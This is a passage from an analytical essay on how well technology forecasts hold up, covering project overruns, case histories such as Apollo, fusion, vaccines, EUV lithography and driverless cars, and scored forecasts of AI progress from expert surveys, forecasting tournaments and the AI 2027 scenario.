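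It is hard to tell how much of the usual delay comes from such incentives. Suppose every NASA sponsor understated the schedule by the same percentage. The average delay of only 7% at level 8 suggests that this percentage was small, so it would explain little of the 78% average delay at level 4. But sponsors of immature technology may understate schedules more, because nobody else can easily show that their dates are unrealistic.

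Honest mistakes can have the same effect. The companies in Merrow and colleagues' study were mostly spending their own money and had good reason to want accurate estimates, yet their early estimates were still far too low. But managers inside a company also compete for its money, so this does not rule out deliberate optimism. *An Assessment of the Inherent Optimism in Early Conceptual Designs* (Freaner, Bitten and colleagues, 2008) points out that a spacecraft at launch can differ greatly from its early design, so an estimator may price the first design correctly and still be wrong about the spacecraft engineers eventually build.

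Reference-class forecasting works without separating these causes, as long as future sponsors and engineers are about as optimistic as past ones. But if sponsors learn that reviewers will add 30% to every schedule, they may submit even shorter schedules.

### Projects that never finish

Dubos and colleagues could calculate a delay only for programmes with a final duration, so their results exclude cancelled ones. GAO's annual assessment also leaves out the M-10 Booker armoured vehicle and an air-launched anti-ship missile, because the Pentagon cancelled both. In the first stage of the RAND research, Merrow and colleagues looked at ten projects for new energy plants. Cost estimates rose sharply for all ten, but companies had built only four of the plants.

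This makes corrected dates too optimistic. Suppose that sponsors cancel 30% of projects that start with immature technology, and that 80% of the rest finish by their corrected dates. Only 56% of all the projects will be complete by those dates. No later date could give an 80% chance of completion, because 30% of the projects never finish.

Cancelled projects matter less to someone forecasting a technology in general, because another team may succeed later. But that team may need years to find funding and repeat earlier work, and the first project's schedule doesn't include those years.

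### Plans and outside forecasts

Project managers know more than most outside forecasters because they have test results and control the design, which they can change to meet a deadline. They may also deliver less than they promised or skip some testing. Military Times reports that the Air Force chose to begin production of a new radar for the B-52 bomber after very little flight testing. A forecaster would therefore need a later date for a fully tested radar than for the start of production.

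Outside forecasts also usually cover more time. A project's schedule starts when it has a budget and a team, so schedules exclude ideas that nobody would fund. A forecaster writing ten years earlier would also have to predict when funding would begin. Project delays therefore probably understate the error in forecasts made before anyone has agreed to build the technology.

Funded projects that finish typically take about 7% to 30% longer than planned when their main components are mature. When an essential component is unproven, the typical delay is probably about 55% to 80%, and the worst projects may take three times as long as planned. The higher range comes from programmes whose technology was immature on average, so applying it to a project with one unproven component assumes that the rest of the project has to wait for that component.

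Fye and colleagues count a forecast as successful if its error is no more than 30% of its horizon. The typical plan with mature components would meet that standard, but the typical plan with an unproven essential component would not, even though both had a list of steps and a budget.

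## Case histories in which path and motive come apart

NASA's spacecraft and the Pentagon's weapons nearly all had both a list of steps and a sponsor, so their schedules can't show what either contributes alone. Some well-known technologies had only one of the two, or lost one partway. Several also have a dated forecast on record, so we can examine what people knew and who was paying when someone predicted the year.

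### The Moon and Mars

In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the decade ended. American astronauts had by then spent a total of 15 minutes in space. Most of the engineering path was already visible. A contractor was developing the engine for a giant rocket, and astronomers had understood the physics of the journey for centuries. NASA had not decided whether to land the whole spacecraft or a small part of it, and nobody had ever joined two spacecraft in orbit, but engineers could at least list these problems, and none required a new principle.

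Rivalry with the Soviet Union motivated the Apollo programme. Kennedy told Congress that the expanded space programme would cost $7–9 billion more over five years. Apollo eventually cost about $25 billion, and Congress kept funding it. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, five months before Kennedy's end-of-decade deadline.

The margin came partly from the choice of deadline. Kennedy's advisers had considered 1967, but NASA's head, James Webb, asked for a later date. If the deadline had been the end of 1967, the programme would have taken about a quarter longer than planned, an ordinary overrun for NASA.

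Two months after the first Moon landing, a group chaired by Vice President Spiro Agnew gave President Richard Nixon options for what to do next. The most ambitious would have sent people to Mars in 1983 and the second in 1986, while the third left the date open. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had already presented a detailed plan in which two ships with nuclear engines would leave Earth in November 1981.

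This plan also had an engineering path, though with wider gaps. Engineers had fired a nuclear rocket engine on the ground that year. But no crew had spent more than two weeks in space, the Mars trip would take nearly two years, and no probe had yet landed on Mars and worked there. Funding ended before anyone had to close these gaps. Americans had won the race to the Moon, and the government had a war in Vietnam to pay for. Nixon approved only the space shuttle, in 1972, and work on the nuclear engine ended the following year. Nobody has been to Mars, 43 years after the planned date of 1983.

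NASA planned both Apollo and the Mars mission within a decade, which makes the pair unusually close to a controlled comparison. It shows that an engineering plan produces nothing without funding. Even if Nixon had funded the Mars mission, people might not have reached Mars in 1983, because the journey was much harder than Apollo and nobody tested the difficult parts.

### Fusion dates with prices attached

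A fusion reactor would produce energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen. It must heat a plasma, a gas of charged particles, to about 100 million degrees and keep it dense enough for long enough that the reactions release more energy than the heating uses. The leading design in the 1970s was the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields confine the plasma.

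Most fusion forecasters have named a year but no budget. The US government's energy agency in 1976, the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), did better in its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*. Its planners reasoned that others would decide how much the country needed fusion and how much to spend on it, so they drew up five plans, called Logics, each with a date for a demonstration reactor. A demonstration reactor is a power station close enough to a commercial one for industry to copy.

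| Plan | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I. Research at a steady level | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II. Moderately expanding | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Plan II is slower than Plan IV but costs more in total, because the laboratories must run for more years. The crash programme is the only plan in which going faster raises the total cost, because it builds more machines at once.

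ERDA described the path in detail. One version of its plan scheduled a test reactor burning deuterium and tritium to start in 1981, a machine to test ignition in 1985, an experimental reactor with a net output of electricity in 1991, and the demonstration reactor in 1998. The planners listed 21 areas of physics and engineering, from plasma impurities to plant maintenance, and set four grades of test for each, ending with a full-scale prototype.

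The planners allowed for the possibility that some steps would fail. They planned to rate the tokamak's physics and engineering as good, fair or poor in 1979 and choose the next machine accordingly. With Plan III funding, the demonstration reactor would start in 1995 in their optimistic case and in 2005 in their pessimistic one. If the results were poor, they would reassess the programme in 1982, and they gave no start date for that case. People who cite the plan as a list of prices tend to forget that, by the planners' own account, experimental results could move the date by ten years or remove it, even if Congress paid in full.

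Congress did not pay in full. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, lists what it appropriated each year. Converting his figures to 1978 dollars gives this comparison, in millions:

| Fiscal year | Plan III | Plan II | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 410 | 303 | 325 |
| 1982 | 755 | 403 | 322 |
| 1985 | 686 | 415 | 273 |
| 1988 | 879 | 572 | 190 |

Actual spending started slightly above the slow plan, fell below it in 1980 and never caught up. It totaled about $4.5 billion from 1978 to 1998, 29% of the cost of Plan III and 41% of what Plan II required by 1998. Under Plan III, $4.5 billion would have lasted until about 1985, when the ignition machine was due. The United States never built that machine, and the Department of Energy, ERDA's successor, cancelled a smaller one in the early 1990s.

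The economic motivation for fusion followed the price and security of energy. According to Rowberg, fusion budgets rose quickly in the 1970s and stopped growing in the early 1980s, as energy became a less important political issue. In 1980 Congress passed a law that set 2000 as the date for a demonstration reactor, but it did not then appropriate the money, so anyone judging economic motivation from the law alone would have rated it far too high.

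The annual cost may have mattered more than the total. In 1979 the Department of Energy estimated that a reactor by 1995 would cost $12.1 billion and one by 2000 would cost $11.9 billion. But the faster plan would have needed more than $1 billion in some years, while the slower one would have peaked at $700 million a year. Rowberg thinks the high annual cost was probably the main reason the government did not choose the faster plan.

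### Was it only the money?

The 1976 forecast that a fusion reactor would run in 1998 depended on Congress spending $15.5 billion. Congress spent less than a third of that, so the forecast was never tested, and supporters of fusion are strictly correct if they say it never failed. The first plan came closest to having its conditions met, and its forecast of "perhaps never" has held so far.

One reason to doubt that money was the whole problem is that the step Congress did fund ran late and missed its goal. ERDA expected the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton to start in mid-1981. It produced its first plasma in December 1982 and did not burn deuterium and tritium until 1993. Congress had expected it to demonstrate breakeven, where the fusion power equals the power used to heat the plasma, but it never did. Rowberg reports that the best ratio of fusion power to heating power any large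 tokamak had reached by 2000 was about 0.6, while a working power station needs more than 10.

The other reason is that the United States was not the only country doing the research. ERDA estimated that it made up about a third of the world's effort, measured in years of work. If that share had held and foreign work had cost the same, the world would have spent about $13.6 billion between 1978 and 1998, nearly the price of Plan III. The calculation is crude because separate national programmes duplicate each other's machines, and Soviet and American physicists did not cost the same. But by 2000 Japan and the European Union each had their own reasons and budgets, and Rowberg describes foreign work as considerably larger than the American programme. Still, no country had an experimental power reactor, which the aggressive plan had scheduled for 1991.

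A conditional forecast is still better than a date alone, because readers can apply their own estimate of the funding. Suppose an engineer in 1976 gave the reactor a 70% chance of running by 1998 if Congress funded it and no chance otherwise, and a political observer gave Congress a 20% chance of funding it. Together, these estimates give a 14% chance of a running reactor by 1998. Someone who forgot the funding condition would have put the chance at 70%, five times too high. Forecasters can always blame the budget if the technology doesn't arrive, so a conditional forecast needs an intermediate step that people fund and can check, such as the Princeton reactor.

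### Thirty years away

Later forecasters mostly went back to naming years. In 1984 members of Congress complained that officials now put practical fusion power 40 to 50 years off. In 1990 a federal committee proposed that a demonstration plant operate by 2025, again on condition that funding rose at once. Funding fell instead, and that date has also passed without a plant.

In *Fusion power's future*, the physicist Peter Turchi (2022) recalls, partly in jest, from 60 years in the field that the promised reactor was always about as many years away as the research had already lasted, whether that was 10, 20 or 30. Laplace's sunrise rule gives almost exactly the same result. After *N* years of failure, the rule puts the chance of failing for another *m* years at (*N* + 1)/(*N* + *m* + 1), which is one half when *m* is *N* + 1. If Turchi's memory is right, the specialists' dates contained no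 more information than the age of the programme.

Published forecasts are less pessimistic. Takeda (2023) collected researchers' expectations and found that the expected wait for a demonstration peaked at 29.2 years in 2006, and the wait for commercial power peaked at 53 years in 2001. In Gizmodo's *Why is fusion energy always 10 years away*, Takeda says that the expected wait for fusion in the 45 publications he reviewed has fallen from 28.3 years two decades ago to 17.8 years now, which he considers progress.

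Over 20 years, the expected wait for fusion shrank by 10.5 years, about half the time that passed, so the expected arrival date moved 9.5 years later. At that rate, fusion would take about 34 years to arrive instead of the expected 17.8. Takeda is chief strategist at a fusion company, though his numbers come from other people's papers.

As of 2026, no fusion reactor supplies electricity. In December 2022, scientists at an American laboratory released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a pellet that had received 2.05 megajoules from lasers, but the lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid. ITER, the international tokamak in France, is due to burn deuterium and tritium in 2039, while private companies promise power in the 2030s. The motive for developing fusion has also revived. Paz-Soldan's *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* adds the electricity demand of new data centres to the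 older arguments about climate and energy security.

### Two vaccines

Funding for an HIV vaccine did not disappear. In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the American health secretary, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS, and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. The first American trial began in 1987, about a year later than she had forecast. People often recall that she promised a vaccine within two years, and there is still none 40 years after it would have been due.

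The two forecasts differ in whether biologists knew a path to the result. In 1984 they knew how to take a protein from a virus and inject it into volunteers, but they did not know what kind of immune response would protect anyone from HIV. Most successful vaccines produce an immune response like that of people who recover from the disease, and nobody was known to have recovered from HIV. The virus also changes quickly and copies itself into the patient's own DNA.

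Governments and foundations later spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on HIV vaccine research. A 2009 trial in Thailand found 31% fewer infections among vaccinated people, but in 2020 researchers stopped a follow-up trial in South Africa because the vaccine did not work. This record suggests that Japan's panels were right to blame technical problems for the lack of a vaccine.

Preventive drugs eventually met the need behind the vaccine forecast. In December 2021 American regulators approved cabotegravir, a drug that people without HIV can take by injection every two months to avoid infection. In 2025 they approved lenacapavir, which needs only two injections a year. None of the 2,134 women who received lenacapavir in one large trial became infected. A 1984 forecast of "an injection that prevents HIV" would therefore have taken 37 years to come true, and there is still no HIV vaccine.

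Covid-19 vaccines show the opposite error, because they arrived earlier than specialists expected. In June 2020 researchers at McGill University asked 28 vaccine specialists when the American public would be able to get a vaccine. Their typical best guess was September or October 2021, and their typical earliest possible date was June 2021. Regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, and every American adult was eligible by 19 April 2021. The specialists had expected public access to take about 15 months, and it took ten. Their forecast was off by a third of its horizon and would narrowly fail the 30% rule that Fye and colleagues used.

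Forecasters had reason to be cautious about how soon a Covid vaccine would arrive, since the fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. But much of the engineering path was already in place. Most people recovered from Covid, so the immune system could clearly fight off the virus. Since the SARS outbreak of 2003, biologists had studied the spike protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells, and they had found a way to hold it in the right shape for a vaccine. Companies had also tested messenger RNA vaccines in people. The first volunteer received a Covid vaccine in March 2020, about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

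Governments then removed the waits between stages by ordering hundreds of millions of doses in advance, a promise to buy of the kind Kremer had proposed, and by paying factories to produce them before the trials had finished. The epidemic also shortened the trials, because a trial ends when enough participants have caught the disease. Pfizer's trial reached 170 cases in less than four months. The specialists mostly underestimated how much spending could shorten steps they already understood.

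Nobody can say how an HIV vaccine would have fared with the budget that COVID-19 vaccines had in 2020. But four decades of HIV funding paid for several complete trials, which failed for biological reasons. More money would have funded more attempts, as it did in Finkelstein's study of vaccine policy, but nobody could have predicted from the funding which of them would work.

### The light source that came late

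Chip makers print circuits with light, and shorter wavelengths allow finer lines. By the 1990s they could see that they would eventually need light with a much shorter wavelength than the ultraviolet they were using. One candidate was extreme ultraviolet, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

Extreme ultraviolet lithography, a method of printing circuits on chips, had clear buyers. In 1997 Intel and other chip makers formed a company that paid American national laboratories about $250 million to develop it. The laboratories demonstrated a full-scale prototype in 2001, and its backers expected to manufacture chips with the method from about 2005. Mass production began in 2019, about 14 years later than expected, after the Dutch firm ASML had spent billions of euros on the machines.

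The principles behind the plan were all known, but the light source was far too weak. The machine makes its light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin, about 50,000 of them a second, and the early sources gave only a small fraction of the power a factory needs. A dim source can still print a perfect chip, but too slowly to pay for the machine. The 2001 prototype therefore proved less than it seemed to, because it showed that the physics worked but not that the machine would be economical enough for buyers.

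This was a harder kind of deadline than Kennedy's, because NASA needed one landing at almost any price, while the chip makers needed a machine that could process more than a hundred silicon wafers an hour, day and night, for less than the alternative. The alternative also kept improving, as in Farmer and Lafond's example of solar power. Engineers put water between the lens and the wafer to get a sharper image from the older light, and exposed each layer several times to make finer lines than a single exposure allowed.

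Chips therefore kept improving through all 14 years of the delay. A forecaster in 2001 could have been right that transistors would go on shrinking and still badly wrong about the tool that would shrink them. In 2012, when the project was seven years late, ASML's three largest customers bought shares in the company and put €1.38 billion into its research, so the economic motive was still growing. Strong demand kept the work going long enough to succeed, but it didn't make the first forecast date any more accurate.

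### Driverless cars

In September 2012 Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years, by 2017. Google's cars had by then driven 300,000 miles under computer control with a person at the wheel. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a commercial taxi service in 2021, and in April 2019 Elon Musk expected Tesla to have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

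The economic motive was clear, since a driverless taxi avoids the largest cost of running a taxi, and investors put in tens of billions of dollars. The engineering path was harder to judge. Engineers knew how to build a car that handled nearly all ordinary driving, and they could measure how often a person had to take over. But they could not list the rare situations that remained, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Because they did not know how many steps were left, they could not predict much about the remaining time from a good record over 300,000 miles. The number of steps was still unknown in 2020, when Evans suggested that the engineering path might have ended.

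Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October of that year. Brin's forecast was three years too early if "experience" means riding without a driver, and about right if rides with a safety driver count, because Waymo began carrying selected members of the public that way in 2017. By April 2025 it provided more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. Driverless taxis now operate in a growing number of cities in America and China, but only within areas their operators have chosen, and no car on sale can drive itself everywhere a person can.

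Ford's forecast is hard to score because the technology arrived on time, with a commercial driverless taxi service operating in 2021, but Ford did not run that service. In 2022 Ford closed the company it had funded to build one. Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, with an employee in the front seat.

The taxis in Phoenix don't refute Evans's suggestion that the path might end before it produces a car that can go anywhere. They do show that a path can stop short of its original target and still produce something people will pay for.

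### Three scientists who did not see it coming

In each of these cases except Covid, people named a date that was too early or roughly right. But in another set of stories, technologies arrive while the best experts still think them impossible or remote. The philosopher Toby Ord tells three of these stories in *The Precipice*, as does Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). Both want readers to stop relying on confident statements that advanced AI is far away.

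In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", but he was in charge of the first one within four years. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew two years later.

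Yudkowsky thinks confident predictions of when a technology will arrive are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. He argues that people who say a technology is fifty years away usually mean they can't see how to build it, which feels the same whether the real wait is fifty years or two. Progress also depends on the people who know most, so everyone else will see even less.

In *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), Michael Aird agreed with much of this but thought the stories were weaker than they look. He went through them one at a time, using mostly Ord's own footnotes.

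Wright's forecast comes from a speech he gave in France in 1908, seven years after the conversation. He may have misremembered it, embellished it for the audience, or said it in 1901 out of frustration without meaning it as an estimate. He never published the forecast. Ord also mentions a long list of scientists who thought heavier-than-air flight impossible. Yudkowsky links to such a list. Aird searched for its first and last quotations and could substantiate only the first.

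Someone asked Fermi what he meant by "remote possibility", and he answered 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Aird points out that a person who gives ten such events a 10% chance each should expect one of them to happen. Fermi's Brier score on this forecast is a very poor 0.81, but one forecast cannot show whether he was badly calibrated.

Rutherford's case has three problems. His remark annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to do what Rutherford had called impossible, so the forecast contributed to its own failure. Historians disagree about when Szilard had the idea and how complete it was. Rutherford may also have been hiding his real opinion because he feared a weapon.

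When a government hides a project, people's surprise at the result is poor evidence about how well they foresee work done in the open. Yudkowsky notes that most of the world learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima, but Aird replies that this was a secret project in wartime. Harry Truman did not hear of the bomb until he became president, though people in the British, German and Soviet nuclear programmes knew such a weapon might be coming.

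### The replies to Aird

The first commenter under *Failures in technology forecasting?* objected that everything Aird had checked turned out to be accurate, and that the rest was speculation about what Fermi and Wright might have meant. The Rutherford story became stronger, because a great physicist had no idea that his dismissal would lead to the discovery. If confident denials regularly provoke someone to disprove them, the technologies experts dismiss most firmly are the ones to worry about.

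Aird accepted part of this but still doubted that such provocation is common enough to outweigh ordinary errors and whatever accuracy experts have, and a single case is not much evidence that it is.

The commenters disagreed about Fermi. One said that learning of Fermi's ten per cent estimate changed how the story looked. Another replied that a forecast so badly worded that listeners take it for "no" is as dangerous as a wrong one. The second commenter also thought the exact figure was a distraction, because in 1939 Fermi lacked most of the information he needed to decide whether a chain reaction was possible.

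In all three cases, the engineering path was still uncertain at the time. Rutherford was talking about splitting atoms by bombarding them one at a time, which does use more energy than it releases. Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction in 1933 but no material to try it on, because nobody discovered until the end of 1938 that neutrons could split uranium nuclei. In early 1939 Fermi did not yet know whether splitting uranium would release enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. In the summer of 1901 the Wrights' glider performed much worse than the published tables of lift had led them to expect, so that autumn they built a wind tunnel and measured some two hundred wing shapes themselves.

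Each man spoke when a necessary step was missing, and somebody supplied it soon afterwards. Rutherford also seems to have judged the goal by the one route he knew, a mistake Gwern describes in *Technology Forecasting*. The stories are good evidence that an expert's failure to see a path is a poor guide to how long the wait will be, but they are not evidence that experts do badly when they do see one. Kennedy's date was eight years away, well beyond Yudkowsky's one or two, and NASA met it. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that NASA was the leading project and that his warning was for people outside it.

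A missing step doesn't mean success is close, either. Biologists in 1984 did not know what would protect people from HIV, and they still don't. Someone who had noted the missing step in each of the four cases would have waited 2, 3 and 9 years in three of them, and more than 42 years so far for HIV.

Aird's most damaging objection is that Ord and Yudkowsky presumably looked for examples of a certain error, or used ones they already knew, rather than sampling forecasts at random. If experts had made 1,000 confident forecasts about technology and 99% were right, there would still be ten failures, more than either writer needed. The same three stories would also have been available if 99% had been wrong, so they are very weak evidence of how reliable expert forecasts are. Aird adds that clear cases may be hard to find, since several authors keep using the same few murky ones, though he had not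 searched for any.

One reader pointed out a limit to this objection. If only about a hundred technologies have been as important as flight and nuclear weapons, then those two surprises mean that at least 2% of such technologies caught nearly everyone unprepared. For a danger on the scale of nuclear war, 2% is worth attention, but this is a much weaker claim than saying that experts cannot foresee a technology's arrival.

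### What a handful of cases can support

The dated forecasts compare as follows. "Too early" means that the named year came before the technology did.

| Forecast | Path at the time | Motive | Arrival | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1901: powered flight in 1951 | Missing a step | Weak | 1903 | 48 years too late |
| 1961: Moon landing by 1969 | Mostly visible | Strong | 1969 | None |
| 1969: people on Mars in 1983 | Drawn, with large gaps | Withdrawn | Not yet | At least 43 years too early |
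| 1976: fusion demonstration in 1998, if funded | Drawn, physics uncertain | Faded | Not yet | At least 28 years too early, but the condition failed |
| 1984: HIV vaccine in trials by 1986 | Clear | Strong | 1987 | 1 year too early |
| As remembered: HIV vaccine by 1986 | Missing a step | Strong | Not yet | At least 40 years too early |
| 2001: chips made with extreme ultraviolet in 2005 | Drawn, light source too weak | Strong | 2019 | 14 years too early |
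| 2012: public rides in driverless cars by 2017 | Number of steps unknown | Strong | 2020 | 3 years too early |
| 2020: Covid vaccine for the public in autumn 2021 | Clear | Very strong | Spring 2021 | 5 months too late |

Rutherford and Fermi are absent because neither named a year.

Forecasts with a clear path did best in these cases, but that means very little, because the cases are famous and whoever picks them knows how they ended. Aird makes the same objection to Ord's cases. The people who rated the paths also know which gap proved fatal. In 2001 an engineer might well have called the path to extreme-ultraviolet chips as clear as the path to the Moon had been in 1961, since both had known physics and a list of unfinished parts.

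Selected cases can still refute a general rule, because one exception is enough, regardless of how it was found. The HIV case shows that sufficient demand and money do not always produce a technology within a few years. The extreme ultraviolet case shows that even with an engineering path and a determined buyer, a forecast date is not always reliable to within a few years. Mars is a weaker exception to the idea that a path is enough, because its path had gaps. The missile mail of 1959 is a clearer exception.

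The table has no case of a technology that arrived on its predicted date with neither a path nor a motive. Such cases may exist, but the table lists famous forecasts, and a lucky guess about something nobody wanted would not have become famous.

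## AI forecasts whose dates have come

People have made many forecasts about AI, often with short horizons, so researchers can score whole sets of them instead of picking famous cases. Some forecasts predict a measured quantity, such as a company's revenue or the best score on a test. Others predict when a defined system will arrive, such as a machine that can do any job. The two kinds need separate scores, because success at one may be weak evidence of success at the other.

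Most of the early forecasts were about when AI would reach some capability, and they did badly. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match 40 years later. In 1965 Simon expected that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky thought researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

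Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined the later record in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). Of the 257 AI predictions they collected, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts gave much the same dates as amateurs, and recent forecasts had much the same horizons as those that had already failed. As in the Japanese forecasts about cancer, the horizon stayed at about 20 years. Armstrong and Sotala also found no sign that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, as is popularly suspected.

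### One year of test scores

Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. The first five rows are benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models.

| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
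| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

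The forecasters were almost exactly right about two of the benchmarks, too cautious about two and too optimistic about one, SWE-bench Verified. Flaws in that benchmark may partly explain the error. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions.

The forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They underestimated revenue partly because they started from an old figure, but tripling the correct one would still have given only $19.2 billion. They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official danger rating for its models in computer security, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for biological, chemical and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for those answers is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each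 time, though three questions are a very small sample.

Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They predicted higher benchmark scores than the other half did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy in forecasting benchmark scores a year ahead is therefore little help in deciding whose date for AGI to trust.

Forecasts about the AI industry are hard even one year ahead. The annual *State of AI Report*, written by investors and researchers, ends with predictions for the following year, which its authors later grade themselves. State of AI Report's *Predictions* lists 69 forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%. The forecasts made in 2025 did worse, with two hits, five partial successes and three misses.

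### Researchers who expected slower progress

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and some of the milestones it asked about have arrived far ahead of the median forecast. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student had scored 90. The exam was already public, but the result came about 25 years earlier than forecast, so the forecast would still be much too late even if AI needed several more years to match the best students on unseen problems.

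Other milestones are not yet due. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the 2,778 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment website from scratch, fine-tune a language model without help, and write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new work. Judges will find it easier to agree on whether AI has met the website milestone than the song milestone.

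The surveys also ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports how the year by which the researchers gave it a 50% chance has changed:

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
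| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts collected the last set of answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, so they predate most of the results in this section. The 2023 questions were almost the same as the earlier ones, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so new wording does not explain the 12-year jump after 2022.

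None of these dates has come, so the forecasts cannot yet be scored. But between 2016 and 2024 the expected date moved 19 years earlier, while the date for fusion power moved later. Anyone who relied on the 2016 figure would have planned for a wait more than twice as long as researchers expected in 2024.

The wording of a question affects forecasts even more than the year it is asked. When the 2024 survey asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. That is 56 years later than the date for every task, although the two ideas are nearly the same. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that each date also depends on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves.

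Only 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups had responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates, which eases the concern that those who replied differed from those invited. But the surveys go to people who publish at academic conferences, where the leading AI companies now publish less, so the people closest to the newest models are probably under-represented among those invited.

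### Tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tests whether skilled forecasters do better than specialists. Its 2022 tournament included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the superforecasters expected an "advanced AI" in 2060 and the experts in 2046. To qualify, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test (convincing a sceptical questioner that it is human), answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and learn an old video game quickly.

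Neither date has arrived, but another of the tournament's questions has been settled. The superforecasters, who had the better general forecasting record, expected AI to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the AI specialists expected it in 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025, earlier than either group expected.

Their longer-range answers also contradicted each other. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters gave a median 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. The second period includes the first, so the second probability cannot be lower. People who give such answers probably have no settled view about events that far away.

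FRI now surveys a standing panel of experts called LEAP. The median expert forecast that in 2026 the best AI would solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems, but AI has already solved 33%. The panel also forecast AI's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes 80% of the time. By May 2026, models had nearly reached the horizon the panel expected at the end of the year.

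Some of LEAP's answers are easy to misread. After readers complained, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected how *Introducing LEAP* described a question about rapid progress by 2030. The average expert thought that 23% of the panel would eventually say that the rapid scenario best matched events. This is not the same as giving the scenario a 23% chance, because an expert could expect about a quarter of the panel to choose it and still be certain that most would not.

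### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 a small research group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group checked the story's numerical predictions and estimated that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted.

That average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, while the scenario had predicted 85%. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the group's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in its published graph. The two ratios differ because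 the graph contained an error.

The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the group averaged within each subject first. A simple average of all 15 would have been 75%.

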